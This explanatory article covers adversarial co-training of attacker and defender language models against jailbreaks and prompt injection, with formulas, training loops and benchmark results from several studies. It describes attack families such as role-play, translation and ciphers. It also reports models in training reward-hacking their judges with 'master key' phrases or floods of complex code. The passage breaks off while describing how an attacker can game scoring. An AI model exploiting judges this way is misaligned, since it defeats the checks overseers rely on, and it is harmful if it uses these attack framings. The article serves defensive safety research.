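# Adversarial training with a co-evolving attacker and defender: how it works and where it fails against adaptive attacks

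## Background: adversarial training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to attack. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train the model on those inputs until it handles them correctly. The model being trained is called the defender, and the attacker is whatever produces the hostile inputs, which can be a simple search procedure or a second model. In co-training, which many papers call co-evolution, the attacker also keeps learning as the defender changes.

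Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers in the 2010s. Developers now also use it on language models, including agents, which act for a user by browsing the web, editing files or sending email. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and then used to harden GPT-5.6. A defender that beats the attacker it trained with may still lose to a later attacker that adapts to it, and the central question about the method is how often this happens.

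### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common kinds of attack on language models by whose wishes they go against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer to get help that the model has learned to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to write that word. The chatbot refuses a user who asks for it outright, but when another user asks what goes into a certain red herbal tea, it lists hibiscus among the ingredients. The second user has jailbroken the chatbot, though harmlessly. Real jailbreaks also rely on rewording, role-play or an indirect approach,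 but attackers use them to get dangerous information.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example of prompt injection. A user asks an assistant to research apartments that meet certain criteria. An attacker has planted text in one listing to convince any AI that reads it to pick that listing, whatever the user wants. If the attack works, the user gets a poor recommendation. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model through content it reads while doing the task. The same technique can make an agent with mailbox access forward bank statements to a stranger.

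### The min-max objective

The mathematics of adversarial training comes from image classification, where an attack is a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to compute such changes. Their method takes the gradient of the model's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) with respect to the pixels, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. They then trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, recomputing the attacks as the model changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so this result doesn't establish resistance to stronger attacks.

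Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim in a general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, 𝔼 an average over labelled images drawn from the distribution 𝒟, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The set 𝒮 contains every change δ that the attacker may make, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average loss low under those worst changes. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes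 this as alternating best responses in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The formula is appealing because a small loss at the true inner maximum guarantees that no change in 𝒮 can fool the model. Mądry and colleagues approximated that maximum by taking many small gradient steps, moving the image back inside 𝒮 whenever a step left it. Their best models kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a set of small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried.

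### A learned attacker for language models

Text fits this scheme badly. Nobody can shift a word by a thousandth of its value, and a sentence has no obvious neighbourhood of harmless variations. The goal differs as well. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that an image classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, while a language model should avoid harmful output regardless of which prompt draws it out. Some methods keep the old mathematics by perturbing the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. Co-training puts a second language model in place of the inner maximum. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the resulting game as

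$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\phi(y_A,\,y_D)\,\big]$$

The attacker π_A writes a prompt y_A, the defender π_D writes a response y_D, and a judge r_φ scores the pair between −1 and 1. The average 𝔼 now runs over the prompts and responses the two models produce. Because the score measures good behaviour, whereas the image loss measured failure, the attacker now minimises the score and the defender maximises it.

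Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for this game at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. They assume that a flat refusal always scores zero. The defender must then average at least zero at equilibrium, since otherwise it would do better by refusing everything. No single prompt can push the score below that average, since the attacker would do better by switching to it. The defender therefore scores zero or more on every prompt, which counts as safe. The proof covers only the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede is hard to reach exactly, and it guarantees only that the judge would rate the responses as safe.

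*MAGIC* (2026), a related co-training method, treats the game as sequential. It sets a stricter target in which the defender gives its best response to each prompt separately, including prompts that its training partner would never send but a later attacker probably would.

Other researchers doubt that the game is zero-sum at all. If the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, it can win by reducing the defender to gibberish, according to Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They give the two models separate rewards, which turns the single formula into two linked ones:

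$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}}-\beta\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{ref}}}\right],\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

The attacker is ρ and the defender π. The second term in each formula penalises a model for drifting from a reference model, which keeps the attacks readable. β sets the strength of the penalty. Both groups also need a substitute for the set 𝒮. Their attackers rewrite a given request and lose reward if the rewrite changes what is being requested.

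### Why measured robustness is a lower bound on risk

The guarantees above depend on an attacker that finds the worst attack, and real attackers find only some of the attacks that exist. Write δ̂ for the change that a particular search turns up. By the definition of a maximum,

$$L(\theta,\,x+\hat\delta,\,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

and the same holds after averaging over inputs. The loss that developers measure during training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low value can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker is weak, and the number alone cannot settle which. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, warned that such bounds can give "a false sense of security". With a better search they cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' models to 88.36% on digits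 and 44.03% on photographs.

Those drops are small, and images are the favourable case. The allowed changes form a small, well-defined region, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around an image, the losses clustered tightly. No comparable check is possible for text. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 to the power 100 such strings.

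A better search within 𝒮 would still leave attacks outside 𝒮 untested. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that the worst case near a given set of inputs is only a lower bound on the worst case over all inputs. Hu and colleagues see this gap as the main weakness of current language-model training. Training finds strong attacks close to the prompts in its dataset, but the dataset covers too little of ordinary language. As a result, the model resists an optimised attack string but complies when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

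### Static and adaptive attacks

A test measures a defence only against the attacks it includes, so the choice of attacks matters a great deal. A static attack predates the defence and does not change in response to it. A typical static test replays a published list of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence by studying its design, trying something, and revising it based on the response. Running a standard search algorithm against a new defence falls in between, since the search responds to the defence's outputs but nobody has fitted the method to its design. Nasr and colleagues do not count that as adaptive. They broke 12 published defences, with attack success rates above 90% in most cases, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found rates near zero.

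The attacker in co-training is adaptive by design, but it adapted to earlier versions of the defender, and the defender adapted in response. A harder test is to train a new attacker against the frozen defender after co-training ends.

### Threat models

A threat model states which attacks a defender should withstand. Chouldechova and colleagues break it into a criterion for success, a distribution of goals that attackers might pursue, and the conditions under which attackers work. Their hibiscus rule is an example of a criterion that is precise but unrelated to safety.

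The conditions cover what the attacker can see, change and query. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see either the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs or only the final text.

GPT-Red's training, for example, fully specifies what someone attacking an agent can see and do. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the file or tool output that it will tamper with. It may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a limited set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It can test attacks on the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response.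 Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. Without these checks, the attacker could earn reward by editing things that no real outsider controls, and the defender would learn little.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure of an attack is its success rate, a name that covers two different quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of individual attempts that succeed. The rate per case is the share of test cases in which at least one of up to K attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, the two are related by

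$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts and so has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each without a jailbreak. For half the requests, a language model that judged the responses by their content rated at least one as a success.

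Because real cases differ in difficulty, the attack success rate per attempt and the rate per case don't determine each other. Suppose two defenders both fail on 10% of attempts, but one fails a tenth of the time on every case, while the other always fails on a tenth of the cases and never on the rest. After 50 attempts per case, attacks have succeeded on 99.5% of cases against the first defender and 10% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. When they made a model's output more random, its average failure rate per attempt stayed roughly flat over most settings, but the failures spread across more requests, so the rate per case rose.

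Both quantities also depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a language model that assessed the content of the answers counted 2.7%. On one of the three models, many of the supposed successes were answers that merely translated the request back into English.

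A defender can bring its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so training and testing must also track over-refusal, the refusal or abandonment of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues include harmless seed requests for this reason. One seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites the harmless request to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses it. An agent can fail in an equivalent way by dropping the user's task when it encounters a suspicious web page, so OpenAI's defenders earn reward both for resisting the attack and for finishing the task.

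### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Attackers and defenders both start as existing language models, and most of their further training uses two techniques. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make desired answers to example prompts more likely, by minimising −log π(y | x) over pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y. For example, a defender might train on jailbreak attempts, each paired with a well-written refusal. The technique is stable and simple, but someone has to supply the answers.

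Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model produces responses, a judge assigns each a reward, and the update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Usually a penalty discourages the model from straying far from its starting point. This method suits an attacker because nobody can write out in advance the attacks that will beat a defender still in training. The attacker can still miss attacks, because the update can only reinforce what the model has already tried, and a type of attack that never comes up in sampling never receives a reward.

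Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning are easy to combine. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single model to play both attacker and defender. They found that training only on rewards from the game could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so they added supervised fine-tuning on general-purpose answers.

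## How the training loop works, round by round

A co-training run works through a collection of seed requests, some harmful and some harmless. The pseudocode below follows *MAGIC*, where one model stays frozen while the other learns.

```
 1. Repeat for each round:
 2.     Freeze the attacker.
 3.     Repeat for T_D steps:
 4.         Draw a batch of harmful and harmless seed requests.
 5.         The attacker writes one rewrite of each seed.
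 6.         The defender writes G answers to each rewrite.
 7.         The judge scores every answer.
 8.         Update the defender to favour its higher-scoring answers.
 9.     Unfreeze the attacker and freeze the defender.
10.     Repeat for T_A steps:
11.         Draw a new batch of seed requests.
12.         The attacker writes G rewrites of each seed.
13.         The defender writes one answer to each rewrite.
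14.         The judge scores every answer.
15.         Update the attacker to favour rewrites that led to low defender scores.
16.     Unfreeze the defender.
17. Keep the final defender.
```

The model being trained produces several samples for each input because the update compares them. MAGIC uses four samples per input, switches between training the attacker and the defender every 15 steps, and stops after 200 steps. Half of its 30,000 seed prompts are harmless, to discourage the defender from refusing harmless requests.

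### Updating both sides at once

Freezing one model gives the other a fixed opponent to train against. The attacker faces the same defender for 15 steps, so a lasting rise in the attacker's success rate comes from better attacks. But each exchange trains only one model, and the frozen one keeps its weaknesses until its next turn.

Liu and colleagues update both sides together in Self-RedTeam. A frozen copy of the current model produces a batch of rewrites and answers, the judge scores them, and a single update uses both sides' scores. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, also update both sides together, but with two separate models. Their attacker builds whole tasks for a tool-using agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. It builds several tasks for each seed, the defender attempts each task several times, and both models then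 learn from all the attempts.

With simultaneous updates, both models train on every exchange, so neither falls behind. But each trains against an opponent that changes in the same step, so an improvement may already be out of date. None of these studies compares the two schedules with everything else held equal, so the choice between them rests mostly on argument.

### One GRPO update, worked through

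Steps 8 and 15 of the pseudocode leave out how the update works. MAGIC and AgentSafeEvo both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that grades each sample against the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for sample i, and A_i is its advantage, which is positive if the sample did better than the group average. Suppose the attacker writes four rewrites of one harmful request. The first draws out a harmful answer and earns 1, while the other three meet refusals and earn 0. The mean is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is

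$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-0.25)^2+3\,(0-0.25)^2}{4}}\approx 0.433$$

The successful rewrite therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the successful rewrite more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also caps the increase, so the successful rewrite stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update.

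Training reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. If two of the four rewrites had worked, each success would have had an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If three had worked, the advantage of each success would have been only 0.58.

When all four rewrites fail, every reward equals the mean and every difference is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, which would leave the formula undefined, so in AgentSafeEvo Wang and colleagues set all advantages in such a group to zero. The attacker learns nothing from that request. It also learns nothing when all four succeed. (Real reward formulas often include other terms, such as points for correct formatting. These can still differ between failed attacks, but they teach the attacker nothing about what works.)

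This happens often when the attacker is weak. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of success, all four fail in 81% of groups (0.95⁴). At a 1% chance, all four fail in 96%. An attacker that starts out weak therefore wastes most of its training against a strong defender.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, met the same problem on the defender's side when hardening Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model refused nearly all plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all of the attacker's successful rewrites, so the answers within each group scored almost alike. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on those rewrites from 0% to 48%. The team then sampled many answers from this half-trained model, kept the best refusals, and used another model to write refusals for the rewrites that the half-trained model never refused. A final round of supervised fine-tuning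 on these refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, made the defender's behaviour more consistent.

The zero-advantage problem can also set the two models' needs against each other. The attacker earns most from a task that the defender fails on every attempt, but the defender learns nothing from such a task. In AgentSafeEvo, Wang and colleagues therefore multiply both models' advantages by a weight for each task:

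$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|}$$

σ_i is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, and σ̄ is the average of these deviations over the tasks built from the same seed. λ sets how much the weights can vary. Tasks that the defender sometimes passes and sometimes fails count for more than tasks with the same result every time.

Self-RedTeam takes one sample per prompt instead of a small group and compares its reward with the rest of the batch, separately for attacks and defences. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks several rewrites of a prompt by how much more likely each makes a bad answer than a good one, and trains the attacker to prefer the highest-ranked rewrite to the lowest. Because this score is continuous, it can rank the rewrites even when none of them breaks the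 defender. The defender trains on the highest-ranked rewrite, paired with a good and a bad answer from an existing dataset.

### One model or two

Self-RedTeam gives a single model different instructions for attacking and defending. Before each message, the model writes reasoning that its opponent does not see. A typical run takes only two to four hours on four graphics processors. The two roles have opposite goals, and Liu and colleagues found it critical to compare attacks only with other attacks, and defences only with other defences, when computing advantages.

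*MAGIC* uses separate models for the attacker and defender, on the argument that when both roles share parameters, an update that improves the attacks can undo part of an update that improves the defence. Developers can also prepare the two models differently, teaching the attacker to write jailbreaks without teaching the defender to do the same. This setup needs more hardware, with four graphics processors for each role.

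MAGIC's defender did better than Self-RedTeam's in direct comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, 36.5% of the adversarial prompts in the WildGuardTest benchmark drew harmful answers before further training, compared with 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC. However, the model that graded this test also supplied the rewards in MAGIC's training, while Self-RedTeam trained with a different judge.

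The gap shrank when GPT-4o judged the answers and standard attack algorithms ran against each defender. PAIR, which uses a language model to revise its prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 44.4% of test cases against the original model, 31.9% against Self-RedTeam's version and 25.3% against MAGIC's. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up its own attack strategies, reached 75.0%, 66.9% and 54.7% against the same three models. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 85.4% against MAGIC's version, down from 94.9% against the original. Since the systems also differ in their judges, update rules and attacker preparation, these results don't show how much the separate models contributed.

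The two teams also reached different conclusions about private reasoning. In MAGIC, only the attacker uses it. When the developers added it to the defender, the defender answered 70.0% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, down from 94.5%. In Self-RedTeam, a Llama-3.1-8B defender answered 85.2% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks when it reasoned first, but only 52.8% when it did not. The effect probably depends on the model, since Liu and colleagues saw little difference on Qwen models.

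### How the attacker gets started

An ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker, partly because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. MAGIC first fine-tunes its attacker on 8,800 existing rewrites that cover 20 techniques, such as role-play, technical language, persuasion, ciphers and translation. The dataset did not include the reasoning behind these rewrites, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a plausible version for each. The training data also included 20,000 harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. During reinforcement learning, the attacker began to combine techniques that the examples had shown separately. For example, it turned a request into a role-play and then translated it into French.

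Unexpectedly, preparing the attacker made the finished defender give harmful answers to more of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a large collection of synthetic jailbreaks (19.8%, up from 8.0%). But it also made the defender more useful, raising the share of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless prompts that it answered from 87.6% to 96.8%. The better attacker seems mainly to have taught the defender to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

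In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten papers on jailbreaking. Their attacker, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and little safety training, turned these strategies into prompts for about 4,000 harmful requests. When an attack failed, the attacker analysed why and proposed a new strategy. Twice in each round, the team fine-tuned the attacker on its successful attacks. This technique, called rejection fine-tuning, needs no advantage estimates because it discards the failures.

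The first defender was RR, an open model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. Each round ended with supervised training on the successful attacks, paired with refusals. This training always restarted from the original RR to limit forgetting. The team also mixed in 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

After each stage, the team tested the models on 100 new requests, with eight attacks per request. They counted a request as broken if any attack worked.

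| Stage | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| First attacker, before training, against RR | 55% |
| Attacker after round one, against RR | 73% |
| Same attacker, against the defender after round one | 4% |
| Attacker after round two, against the same defender | 9% |
| Same attacker, against the defender after round two | 7% |

The attacker's methods changed as the defender improved. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of its successes in the first round and under 5% in the second, when abstract technical language and indirect questions worked best. The attacks also transferred to LAT, another hardened model that had no part in the training. Their success rate against LAT rose from 39% to 57% and then to 60%.

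The final 7% was measured with an attacker that had trained against the previous defender, and no attacker ever trained against the final defender. The drop from 9% to 7% is only two requests, so it is weak evidence about whether the second round helped against this attacker.

The team also ran Simple Adaptive Attack, a published method outside the training loop that tunes its prompt to the target. It succeeded 100% of the time against RR, 96% after round one and 38% after round two. The first round had cut the success rate of the attacker used in training from 73% to 4% but barely affected this outside attack. However, the 100% for RR came from a rule-based judge, and a language model that graded the same answers labeled most of them safe.

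As the attacker, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model succeeded on only 8% of requests after the first round, while a reasoning model of the same size succeeded on 52%. The defender's average score on general benchmarks stayed at about 56%, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

In CHASE, the attacker learned from reward alone, without jailbreak examples or templates. Its instructions asked only for one rewrite that kept the original intent. It wrote eight rewrites per request, and its reward depended on whether the defender gave a detailed harmful answer that matched the original request. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that it settled on fictional and role-play framings, which also dominate human-written jailbreaks. It may not have discovered these entirely on its own, since the original training data of a 14-billion-parameter language model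 probably included text about jailbreaks.

The team tested the defender on five attack methods it had not trained on, scoring its responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one round, a reduction of 43.2%. It fell to 0.162 after the second round and 0.115 after the third, which is 76.0% below the original model's score.

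The averages hide large differences between attacks. AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, and its score on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 0.509 to 0.128 in the first round. PAIR's score fell only from 0.705 to 0.565 in that round and was still 0.278 after the third. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the way PAIR uses the defender's refusals to rewrite its prompts, a tactic the defender had not been trained against. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu became more effective, but its score remained low, rising from 0.040 to 0.115.

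The first-round defender also became much more cautious. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are written to sound dangerous. It answered only 8% of the XSTest prompts that involved a game or a story, so it seems to have partly learned to refuse fictional prompts regardless of what they request. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

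### Does a moving attacker beat a fixed one?

Most of the results above compare a co-trained defender with the model it started from, and any reasonable safety training would probably improve on that model. A more useful baseline is a defender trained for just as long against fixed attacks.

In a related experiment in the CHASE paper, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their training with attacks from PAIR in place of their own attacker's rewrites. The resulting defender reduced the average score by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for CHASE. It did far better against PAIR, with reductions of 87.3% and 72.3% on the two sets of requests, compared with 28.3% and 19.9% for CHASE, but it gained little against the other methods. Both defenders trained for one round on a fixed collection of attacks, so the experiment shows the value of a broader collection rather than of an attacker that keeps changing.

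Liu and colleagues ran a closer test, using the same reinforcement learning method to train some defenders with self-play and others on fixed prompts (defender-only training). The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with defender-only training first and self-play second. Both versions include the extra fine-tuning on general-purpose answers.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
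|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0 / 24.5 | 65.5 / 53.9 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 19.3 / 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 / 17.9 | 56.6 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 15.9 / 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2 / 8.0 | 50.5 / 37.2 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 8.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 / 9.4 | 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 13.7 / 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without its refusal training | 25.1 / 13.8 | 43.2 / 24.0 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 26.0 / 22.1 |

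Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak for every model. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain seed requests for training, although the test used its separate adversarial prompts. On DAN, a collection of prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, self-play was very slightly worse for four of the five models. Results were mixed on HarmBench, which here consists of 1,500 attacks computed in advance against other models.

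Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play had a larger advantage over defender-only training. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, 31.8% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against the self-play defender, compared with 59.4% against the defender-only version. But the self-play defender answered 94.0% of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, while the defender-only version answered 98.5%.

Part of self-play's advantage in this comparison may also come from having any attacker, even one that never improves. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only prompts as static attack data, but their training details suggest that these were the plain seed requests. If so, the defender-only model never trained on rewritten requests.

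Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, because the model had to generate the attacks as well as the answers. With the extra fine-tuning, each took about three and a half hours on Llama-3.1-8B.

All four benchmarks in the table are static. Liu and colleagues also ran the PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming attacks against their finished defenders, but compared the results only with the original models. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and X-Teaming's from 76% to 66%. It is unknown how the defender-only models would have done against the same attacks.

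Wang and colleagues separate the two effects more cleanly in AgentSafeEvo. Their fixed attacker starts with the same training on demonstrations as the one that gets updated, and it writes new tasks throughout the run, but it never learns from the results. They also test a co-trained version without the task weights, which isolates the effect of updating the attacker. All versions start from Qwen3-8B, another small open model.

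| Test | Original | Fixed attacker | Co-trained, no weights | Co-trained, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success (%) | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success (%) | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | not reported | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success (%) | 22.2 | 6.7 | not reported | 6.2 |
| ALFWorld, tasks solved (%) | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
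| ToolHop, questions answered correctly (%) | 21.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 48.0 |

Letting the attacker learn lowered attack success by 8.1 percentage points on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers unsafe behaviour in many simulated environments, and by 5.8 points on MCP Security Bench, which targets the interface between agents and their tools. The largest difference was on AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its own user, though the task weights may account for part of that difference. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, training against the fixed attacker had already removed most of the vulnerability, and co-training added almost nothing. The defender also became better at ordinary work, as the last two rows show, perhaps because the attacker's tasks gave it harder practice in planning and using tools.

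In a similar experiment in *MAGIC*, by contrast, using an attacker that kept training made the defender more useful but somewhat easier to break. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against the full method's defender and 12.7% of the time against one trained with a frozen attacker. The rate was also 12.7% for a defender trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker. But both of these alternatives refused too many harmless prompts. The frozen-attacker version answered 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the full method answered 94.5%. The version without an attacker did well on XSTest but answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, compared with 96.8% for the full method.

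AgentSafeEvo's benchmarks, like those in MAGIC's experiment, contain attacks that do not adapt to the defender. To test the defender against a stronger opponent, Wang and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 100 new seeds. Against the original defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 55.8% before co-training to 92.6% at the end. The final attacker still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender, even though the two had trained together. The test did not include the defender trained with a fixed attacker.

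## How attacks and responses are scored

In co-training, the attacker learns to produce whatever the judge scores as a successful attack, and the defender learns to produce whatever the judge scores as a good response. If the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, one of the models can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

The problem grows as the defender improves. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also counts a fraction f of the failed attacks as successes. If a share q of attacks really succeed, then the share of the attacker's rewards that come from mistakes is

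$$\frac{f\,(1-q)}{q+f\,(1-q)}$$

If f is 2%, the judge's mistakes account for about 2% of the rewards when half of all attacks work, but 66% when only 1% work. A judge that was good enough at the start of training can therefore be misleading by the end, if few attacks still work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such mistakes on the output of five attack methods against four open models. Human labellers checked 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. False positives accounted for much of the apparent success of one attack, Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Judges probably do better on ordinary output,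 since this sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged, but an attacker in training searches for such responses.

### Programs and language models as judges

A program can check the outcome of some attacks. For example, if a prompt injection tries to make an agent send a file to a certain address, the program can look for that action in the agent's log. Wallace and colleagues use such checks to reward both the attacker and the defender in GPT-Red's prompt-injection training. The checks are consistent, and persuasive writing doesn't affect their results. Jailbreaks can rarely be scored this way because no simple program can determine whether an essay gives dangerous help, so developers usually use a language model to grade the response.

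Programs used for scoring can have loopholes too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in programs that check mathematical answers, tool calls and code. Simple search and optimisation methods found wrong outputs that earned high rewards. The paper recommends fuzzing these programs (feeding them many unusual inputs to see what they wrongly accept) before training.

A scoring program can also work as written and still measure the wrong thing. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called StruQ, their attacker could choose both the phrase the model had to output and the prompt around it. The attacker soon learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. It got a high score this way, but the score didn't measure how well the defence worked.

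Much cruder tricks can fool language-model judges. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes "master keys", superficial phrases that a judge accepts as correct answers. In one experiment, a model in training discovered such phrases by itself and ended up writing little more than the opening words of an explanation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests judges for these phrases before training begins. One 27-billion-parameter judge accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer to 1.5% of 471 problems.

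Even uncommon tricks can earn enough reward to become more common. In that study's training setup, a trick that appeared in 4% of responses and fooled the judge 10% of the time would earn about one reward per step, or 300 over a full run. A model had exploited a specially engineered judge after about 300 rewards.

An agent can still exploit a judge that combines a program with a language model. The checking system for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a language model for the parts that a program can't assess. An agent trained on its scores learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model and produced false positives. After the developers added a general check on style, the cheating stopped.

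*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps training the judge along with the attacker and defender. Several other models vote on whether each new response is unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the judge learns from their votes. On 3,000 test responses, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 54.9% to 64.3%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 97.0% to 98.2%. The smaller judge still mislabelled more than a third of the responses, even though the team had kept only test cases on which two labelling methods agreed. Tan and colleagues warn that the training loop may amplify the judge's errors. They don't compare this judge with a fixed one, so the benefit of training it is unclear.

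### How each side can cheat

The easiest way for the attacker to game the scoring is to change the request. If it turns a request for dangerous instructions into a harmless question, the defender will answer helpfully, and a judge that misses the change may count the answer as a successful attack.

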